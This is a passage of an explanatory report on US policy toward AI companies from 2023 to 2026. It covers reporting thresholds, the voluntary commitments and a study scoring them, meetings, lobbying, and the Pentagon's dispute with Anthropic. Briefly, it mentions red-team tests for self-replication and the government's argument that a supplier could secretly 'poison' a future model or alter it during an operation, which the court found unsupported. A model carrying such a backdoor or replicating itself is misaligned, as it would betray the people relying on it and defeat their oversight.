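- who owned and held the weights, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what it had done to reduce the dangers

Until NIST issued testing guidance, the third item covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools and self-replication. These four topics closely follow the first four areas in the July commitments, but the fifth area, societal harms, was missing.

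Officials also had to identify which models to test, and they did so by the amount of computing used in training. By default, a company had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to reach the threshold for a general model, but real training runs are slower because machines rarely work at their theoretical maximum.

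A computing threshold has the advantage that a company can estimate how much computing power it will use before training a model, whereas it can measure the model's abilities only after at least some training. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, since a company could stay below the threshold and still produce a model that was good at hacking. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly.

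Commerce sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline. In September it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

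Because the Defense Production Act concerns military supply, the Commerce Department had to justify a safety measure by what defense contractors needed. It argued that makers of aircraft, missiles and cybersecurity software were coming to rely on AI, so the government had to know which models existed, whether they were reliable, whether an enemy could disable them, and whether terrorists or foreign states could misuse them. This argument had a reasonable basis, because the Act's power to demand information expressly covers studies of the defense industry.

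The reporting duty covered much less than the commitments. It did not require companies to mark AI-generated images or pay people for finding flaws. Companies did not have to pass any test, and Commerce gained no power to delay a release. Commerce also had to keep the reports confidential, so they informed only officials.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), and none of the reasons he gave there concerned AI. In a second order later that month (Federal Register, 2025), he explained the decision, describing existing AI policies as "barriers to American AI innovation". He told officials to identify any action taken under Biden's order that hindered his policy, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed.

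By then agencies had already carried out much of Biden's order, according to Axios (2025), but companies no longer had to share safety test results. The proposed quarterly rule also stopped, the privacy association IAPP reported in *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. The government thus lost regular advance notice of large training runs. It again depended on companies agreeing to share test results, including under the testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024.

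Trump did not revoke the voluntary commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered "substantially the same issues", and no federal regulations do.

### Did the companies keep their promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of whether companies kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and answered each one for all 16 companies. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the question described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest.

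The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests in every listed risk area |
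| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 joined a government-run consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Protecting weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Companies that made no audio or images still got the points |
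| Public reporting | 64% | Every company described what its model could do |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their safety teams |
| Society's challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whether the average is the 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' summary or the 22.9 percent in their results. The two figures differ because Palantir has a score of zero in one part of the paper and full marks in another.

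These scores measure what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence that they were keeping their commitments. A firm with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score zero for protecting its weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that companies could reveal more without harm, since at least one company had disclosed something on each security question.

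High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had rushed its tests of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI also got full marks for rewarding reports of flaws, although Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, had told Transformer a few months earlier that the company's bounty program excluded problems with its models. OpenAI may have since changed the program, or Stein-Perlman and the scorers may have interpreted the ambiguously worded promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly.

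He also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be an early sign of self-replication. Because the commitment was specific, an outsider could ask about a particular test, and the company had to explain why it had done something else.

It is harder to know whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's businesses already fit the commitments better. Some of the later signers hardly developed models at all, so a promise to guard model weights made little sense for them. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but they had to do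 that anyway to sell their products.

### Incumbents and enforcement

Critics objected in July 2023 that the government was letting the largest companies shape the rules. In NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa argued that corporate leaders should take part in the conversation but "should not be leading" it, because they profit from the technology. Victor Menaldo, a political economist, warned that established firms could use the arrangement to their advantage while newcomers had no say.

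The commitments themselves did little to keep newcomers out. Start-ups did not have to sign, and the July version applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, which few start-ups could afford to train. The White House also let more companies join within two months. Menaldo's worry is more convincing about later rules, since Biden's order repeated, with one omission, the red-teaming list that the first seven companies had accepted. Even then, the reporting duty fell mainly on the companies that trained the largest models, many of them incumbents.

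Ajunwa's objection is harder to answer. Officials consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments and met separately with unions and civil rights groups, but only companies signed, and no outside group had a role in checking what the companies did afterwards.

The administration also did not explain how it would enforce the promises. When asked, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients told NPR that "we will use every lever that we have in the federal government" and that legislation was needed, but he did not name a specific lever. Wang and colleagues recommend that each company publish a report six months after signing on what it has done about each commitment. The White House could have asked for this modest step in 2023 without a new law. Anthropic later set up a web page of roughly this kind on its own initiative.

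The administration defended the commitments mainly as a temporary measure. In July it described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and in September the White House called them "an important bridge to government action". Speed was an advantage, as officials got specific promises from seven companies in eleven weeks. Several people told Transformer that this let policymakers try out ideas before putting them into law.

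The administration needed Congress to follow the voluntary commitments with a law, but Congress did not pass one. Biden's executive order was the closest substitute, and it lasted less than fifteen months. Trump also used a voluntary accord when he wanted promises from AI companies in September 2026, and he praised the executives for "self-policing", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

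## How officials and AI executives meet: summits, dinners, hearings and appointments

AI executives have met federal officials often since the 2023 commitments, and most of the meetings ended without a signed promise. Some were filmed and fully transcribed. The public learns at most that others, such as private dinners or lobbyists' phone calls, took place.

### Announcements and summits

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump appeared at the White House with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. They announced Stargate, a new company that would build data centers for OpenAI. Trump said it would invest "$500 billion at least", according to The American Presidency Project's transcript, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With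 Reporters* (2025). OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) said only that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion.

The event let Trump present private investment as a result of his election. Son told him that the partners "wouldn't have decided unless you won", and Ellison said the project would be impossible without Trump. But Ellison also said ten buildings were already under construction in Texas, so part of the project had begun under Biden. In return, Trump promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies generate electricity at their own sites.

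Nobody explained where all the money would come from. SoftBank's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) listed four initial investors (SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX) but not how much each would pay. Son recalled that when he offered Trump $100 billion a month earlier, Trump replied, "go for $200". Within a day Elon Musk, who was working for Trump and also owned a rival AI company, posted that the partners did not have the money, which Altman denied.

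Reporters could have asked about this at the launch, but they began with Trump's pardons for the Capitol rioters. Altman spoke for 72 seconds of the 46-minute event, according to Roll Call (2025). In September 2025 the partners said they had planned sites worth more than $400 billion over three years, a figure that reflected planned rather than actual spending.

Trump presented his AI Action Plan at a Washington summit on 23 July 2025. One of the organizers was the *All-In* podcast, whose hosts include David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser. The plan listed more than 90 federal actions, such as speeding up permits for data centers and increasing exports of American AI. Trump spoke for 97 percent of his session, by Roll Call's count, and the only other speaker was a White House aide.

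The companies had made their requests months earlier, when the White House invited written comments and received more than 10,000. OpenAI and Google both asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted work. The Action Plan does not deal with copyright, but Trump said in his speech that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every book and article. This let him show the companies he agreed with them without instructing any agency to act.

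### The dinner of 4 September 2025

Trump let reporters into the State Dining Room for the start of a dinner with technology executives, and asked several of them what they were investing in the United States. The table compares their answers, from The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), with figures the companies published later.

| Company | Sum named at the dinner | Later figures |
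|---|---|---|
| Meta | At least $600 billion through 2028 | Capital spending of $72 billion in 2025; forecast of $115–135 billion for 2026 |
| Apple | $600 billion, with no period given | Not comparable, because Apple also counts wages and payments to suppliers |
| Google | $250 billion in two years | Capital spending of $91 billion in 2025; forecast of $175–185 billion for 2026 |
| Microsoft | $75–80 billion a year | Capital spending of $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 |

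The later figures are worldwide totals, and the forecasts date from early 2026. Even so, Google and Microsoft seem to have named sums they could easily reach, while Meta's would be harder to reach. At the midpoint of its forecast, Meta would have spent about $197 billion by the end of 2026, leaving about $400 billion for the next two years. Its finance chief later said the $600 billion also covered American hiring and operations.

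A microphone picked up Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, apologizing to Trump afterwards. "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with," he said, according to Fortune (2025). He may have been choosing between two prepared forecasts or looking for a number that would please the President.

He had a reason to please Trump, who said later in the same session that he would soon put a "fairly substantial tariff" on semiconductors but exempt companies building in the United States. Trump added that Apple's Tim Cook "would be in pretty good shape".

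Executives who flattered Trump also let his errors pass. A judge had just ruled that Google, which had lost an antitrust case, would not have to sell its Chrome browser. Trump told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Biden was the one that prosecuted that lawsuit". Pichai said yes and thanked the administration for a "constructive dialogue". Trump's own Justice Department had filed the case in 2020, and his second administration had asked the judge to order the sale.

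The White House collected the compliments in a press release, *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). Musk, who had by then fallen out with Trump, said he was invited but could not attend, according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner* (2025).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dined with Trump on 27 September 2026, according to ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026). Two days later, Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord at a White House lunch. The dinner was private, which may have let the two men speak more frankly after months of conflict between Anthropic and the government, but without a transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether either made the other an offer.

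### Testimony to Congress

An executive can choose what to talk about at a dinner, but at a congressional hearing he has to answer lawmakers' questions, which are often hostile, and he can face up to five years in prison for a knowingly false answer.

Altman testified under oath to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, twelve days after Vice President Harris met him at the White House. He proposed a new federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits.

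Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then pointed out that Altman had not told the senators his worst fear. Altman replied that he most feared the industry causing "significant harm to the world".

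Most of the questions were gentler. Altman had dined with about 60 House members the evening before. Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to enforce the new rules himself. When Altman told him that he had no equity in OpenAI, Kennedy joked that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman later said in an interview that he had a tiny indirect stake through an investment fund. The threat of prosecution does little to bring out such details without follow-up questions.

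On 8 May 2025 Altman appeared before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval, and Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". This is hard to reconcile with his request for a licensing agency two years earlier. He could argue that he had wanted licenses only for models far more capable than those of 2023, and that Cruz had described something broader. Both answers are on the record, so anyone can compare them and ask him what changed.

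### Arguments in public

Officials and executives also deal with each other through interviews and social media. On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would make it cheaper to borrow for chips and data centers. She wrote the same day that the word had made her point unclear and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

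Sacks posted the next day that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed guarantees for building chip factories.

In a letter on 27 October, OpenAI had asked the White House to widen a tax credit to cover AI data centers and to provide grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers that supplied the industry. It did not ask the government to guarantee OpenAI's debts, so Altman's denial was accurate on that point.

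The exchange got a clear answer from the White House in about a day, which a formal application might not have done in months. But Sacks's post is not binding, and officials might reconsider if a failing lab threatened the wider economy. In October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still dismissing the idea that the AI boom posed "systemic" risks, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026).

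On 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on frontier models, Sacks posted that the labs were inviting nationalization. He was no longer Trump's AI adviser, so the companies had to guess whether he was passing on a threat or giving his own opinion. A threat would have been weak, because officials would probably have needed Congress to nationalize the labs.

In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk called for the industry to slow its work on the most advanced models. Bessent responded that the government would not be a "liability shield" for the companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He suspected that they wanted regulation partly to share the blame.

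Bessent returned to the subject in an interview with Axios on 3 October. "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership," he said (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). When the interviewer mentioned executives who wanted regulation, he answered, "Well, then they should slow down."

Bessent had a fair point that a worried company is free to slow its own work. But the executives had proposed that the whole industry slow down. A lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, and an agreement among rivals to slow down could break antitrust law unless the government approved it. Bessent was unwilling to slow the whole industry, because he feared losing the American lead over China.

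### Officials from the industry, and executives in government

Sacks is the best-known official to come from the industry. He joined the White House from Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded, and told guests at the September 2025 dinner that it was an honor to have "a foot in each one of these worlds". He was a special government employee, a status that lets a person work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping an outside job.

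Federal law makes it a crime for such an official to work on a matter that affects his finances, unless he gets a waiver. The White House gave Sacks waivers for cryptocurrency and AI after he had sold some of his holdings, because it judged the rest too small to influence him. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 449 stakes he still held in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest and said that government service had cost him money. The waivers are public, but they do not show how each decision affected each company.

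Executives can also advise the government without leaving their companies. In 2024 Biden's Department of Homeland Security appointed Altman, Amodei, Pichai and others to an AI safety board, which Trump's administration dissolved in January 2025. The head of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, advises Trump on science and technology, as ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026) notes.

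In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technologists as lieutenant colonels to advise the Army part-time on how to use new technology: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the defense software company Palantir, and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. A contract of that size had probably been under discussion for months, and the Army said the officers would not work on projects that could benefit their employers.

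Officials also leave government for AI companies. OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll in 2026, about two months after he left the Pentagon. He was Secretary of the Army when the Army commissioned Weil. The law bars a former official of his rank from lobbying his old department for at least a year, but not from working for a company that sells to it.

### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The figure comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same three months, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

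A lobbying report lists the subjects and agencies involved, but not what anyone asked for. It also leaves out most of what chief executives do themselves, such as spending an evening with the President, because the law counts a person as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client.

The industry also tried to influence who would sit in Congress by spending through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

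Much of this money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave Public First $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go to elections.

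Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Altman had already concluded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

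### Influence or information?

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants stricter limits on political money, argues that the industry's spending buys policy. It counts more than $180 million in gifts to political groups before the midterms. It also claims that earlier spending on Trump's incoming administration brought clear "returns". For example, Altman gave $1 million to the inauguration, and in December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws, as OpenAI had wanted.

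The timing weakens part of this argument. Campaign Legal Center dates the start of the industry's heavy spending to late 2024, but Republicans had promised in their July platform to repeal Biden's AI order. Some donors were probably rewarding a politician who already agreed with them.

A policy change right after a meeting is better evidence of influence than a meeting alone. In April 2025 the administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and within days the company announced that officials had promised to license the sales. But Huang had also been arguing in public that the ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, and some officials had come to agree. He may have won because of his access, his argument or both. Similarly, Trump postponed his AI order in May 2026 after calls from Sacks and industry leaders.

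Access to officials has also failed many times to get companies what they wanted. Two weeks after the September 2025 dinner, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled foreign workers. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Norwegian news site digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. In those six months, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic may have spent more because it was in trouble with the government, so lobbying totals are a poor measure of influence.

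There is less public evidence that these contacts give officials knowledge they lack. Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent became involved in AI policy partly because of warnings about the systems banks use to send money. Advanced models had made the banks more afraid of an outage. That is useful knowledge for a Treasury Secretary, but it may have come from the banks rather than the labs.

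The televised events conveyed very little technical information. At the Stargate launch, Trump asked what AI would do for medicine, and Ellison said it would make a personal cancer vaccine possible in about 48 hours. Ellison's company was already selling computing power to AI companies, and nobody on the stage was there to question his claim. The senators who heard Altman in 2023 were better placed to test his claims, because they had also invited Marcus to testify.

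## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The public knows much more about the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic than about most private meetings between officials and AI executives, because Anthropic sued in March 2026 and the government had to file the emails and memoranda behind its decisions. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

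### Anthropic's defense work and its two exceptions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 they awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

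Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see what officials typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing either ban, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

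In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. In January 2026 Hegseth extended the "all lawful uses" demand to every Pentagon AI contract.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic prohibited. According to WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about uses that the law might permit, now or later. Federal agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI model could combine millions of those records into personal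 profiles. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

Dario Amodei argued Anthropic's case in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that if used for surveillance it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

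The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A developer usually knows its model's failures better than a customer does, and a failure in a weapon could kill the wrong people. The Pentagon could reply that it tests weapons itself and is responsible for the results. On surveillance, Anthropic was at least as worried about Claude working well under outdated laws as about it failing. That worry is reasonable, but it is about what the law should be, which Congress normally decides.

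The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier does not choose how the armed forces use its product. S&P Global reported its position that it could not let a private company dictate how the company's tools were used in a national security emergency. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company whenever they needed an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could hardly plan an operation that depended on such a call. "Mass surveillance" also has no settled legal definition, so an official who was unsure whether the ban applied would have had to ask Anthropic or risk breaking the contract.

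Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. Michael cited one incident in which an Anthropic executive, talking to a Pentagon software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The records do not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, law or Claude's performance. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

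### The last week of February 2026

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses".

Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to military systems and the second that it was essential to them.

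Amodei publicly rejected the terms on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to them.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Neither man cited a law. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, withdrew Claude from its AI service that day. The Treasury and the State Department also cut ties with Anthropic.

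Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" and said it would challenge it in court, but the negotiations continued. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after the posts. It published extracts the next day, but not the whole contract. Critics objected that the surveillance clause was weak, and on 2 March Sam Altman announced stronger wording. He admitted that the rushed deal had looked opportunistic.

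| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's first published terms | Change announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes | None |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | Compliance with existing surveillance law, and no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially |
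| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |

OpenAI's weapons clause was much weaker than Anthropic's ban, because it prohibited only what other rules already prohibited. OpenAI argued that the contract referred to those rules as they stood at the time, so the Pentagon could not escape the limit by changing its policy later. But the existing policy did not rule out fully autonomous weapons. On surveillance, the March wording came close to what Anthropic had asked for, since it covered data from brokers, but the words "intentional" and "consistent with applicable laws" still left Pentagon lawyers some room for interpretation.

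OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would run its models in the cloud, keep its own safeguards on them and involve staff with security clearances. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published on 4 March, Amodei called this "safety theater". He thought the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. He apologized for the memo's tone the next day.

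Politics may explain part of the difference in treatment, given the language of the two posts. But OpenAI also accepted the Pentagon's general rule and wrote its limits mostly in terms of existing law, so officials could sign without admitting that a supplier had overruled them.

### How the designation worked

Commentators disagreed about which law Hegseth had used because he used two, citing them in separate letters that Anthropic received on 4 March. One letter cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

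Congress wrote section 3252 to protect sensitive military computer systems from sabotage through their suppliers. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary of Defense has to:

1. Obtain a joint recommendation from senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.
2. Find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.
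3. Notify committees of Congress and explain which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work.

He can then keep the supplier out of national security systems, as a contractor or subcontractor. Section 3252 gives him no power over other agencies or a defense contractor's unrelated business.

Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the 2018 Act more broadly covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Under the Act, an agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but it can act immediately if national security is urgently at stake.

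In 2025, before the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the Director of National Intelligence used the 2018 Act against Acronis, a Swiss software company. Congress had excluded better-known foreign suppliers, such as Huawei and Kaspersky, through separate laws. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses, so the Pentagon may have used that law against other companies without telling the public.

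The formal letters restricted contractors much less than the posts did. Suppose a company makes aircraft parts for the Air Force and uses Claude to write advertisements for its civilian products. Hegseth's post required it to drop Claude or lose its military business. Under the formal letters, it could keep using Claude for the advertisements but could not use it directly in its Pentagon work. Amodei (2026) therefore told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them.

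Many contractors did not want to rely on that reading. The law firm Venable, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), warned that the legal basis was unclear and advised them to watch developments closely. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of 2026 revenue.

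The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and told them to add the ban to contractors' agreements.

### The California case

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 Act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., while challenges under section 3252 start in a district court. It claimed in both that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its legal authority.

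In San Francisco, Lin blocked the two posts and the section 3252 designation on 26 March while the case continued. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood (Breaking Defense, 2026), and the second designation was indeed still in force.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in her final judgment on 27 August. The government's justification rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael had written on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could do neither, because it cannot access a model once the Pentagon installs it, and any new version is a separate model that the Pentagon tests and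 approves before use.

The government did not dispute this evidence, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect its own moral views. Lin answered that many technology suppliers could do the same, and that officials had given no concrete reason to suspect Anthropic in particular. She read section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

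She also found serious procedural failures. Hegseth told Congress that less intrusive measures would not work but did not discuss any. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating the contract, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Anthropic had no chance to correct the mistake about remote access because it saw the memorandum only after suing.

On free speech, the government argued that refusing a contract term is not speech, and that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin disagreed. Michael had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons the risk had grown. The Pentagon had also recorded no concern about its supply chain in the two years that the two bans had been in place.

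Lin's finding about the motive is open to question. On 24 February Hegseth tied the designation to refusing the terms, which suggests that Anthropic could have avoided it by signing, whatever it had said in public. But the government's lawyers weakened this argument when they told Lin that the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights, which implies that signing would not have removed the risk.

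Anthropic lost one significant claim, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using Claude. It cited the 1952 steel seizure case, but Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers. She still ruled against most of the agencies that had followed his order, because they had punished protected speech and given no prior notice. Gellis and Masnick (2026) reported in *supply chain risk* that she canceled the section 3252 designation and issued a permanent injunction.

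### The Washington case

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the second designation while they reviewed it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict.

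At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the technology's unpredictability and a lack of trust in its supplier might be enough to justify the designation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth had overreached.

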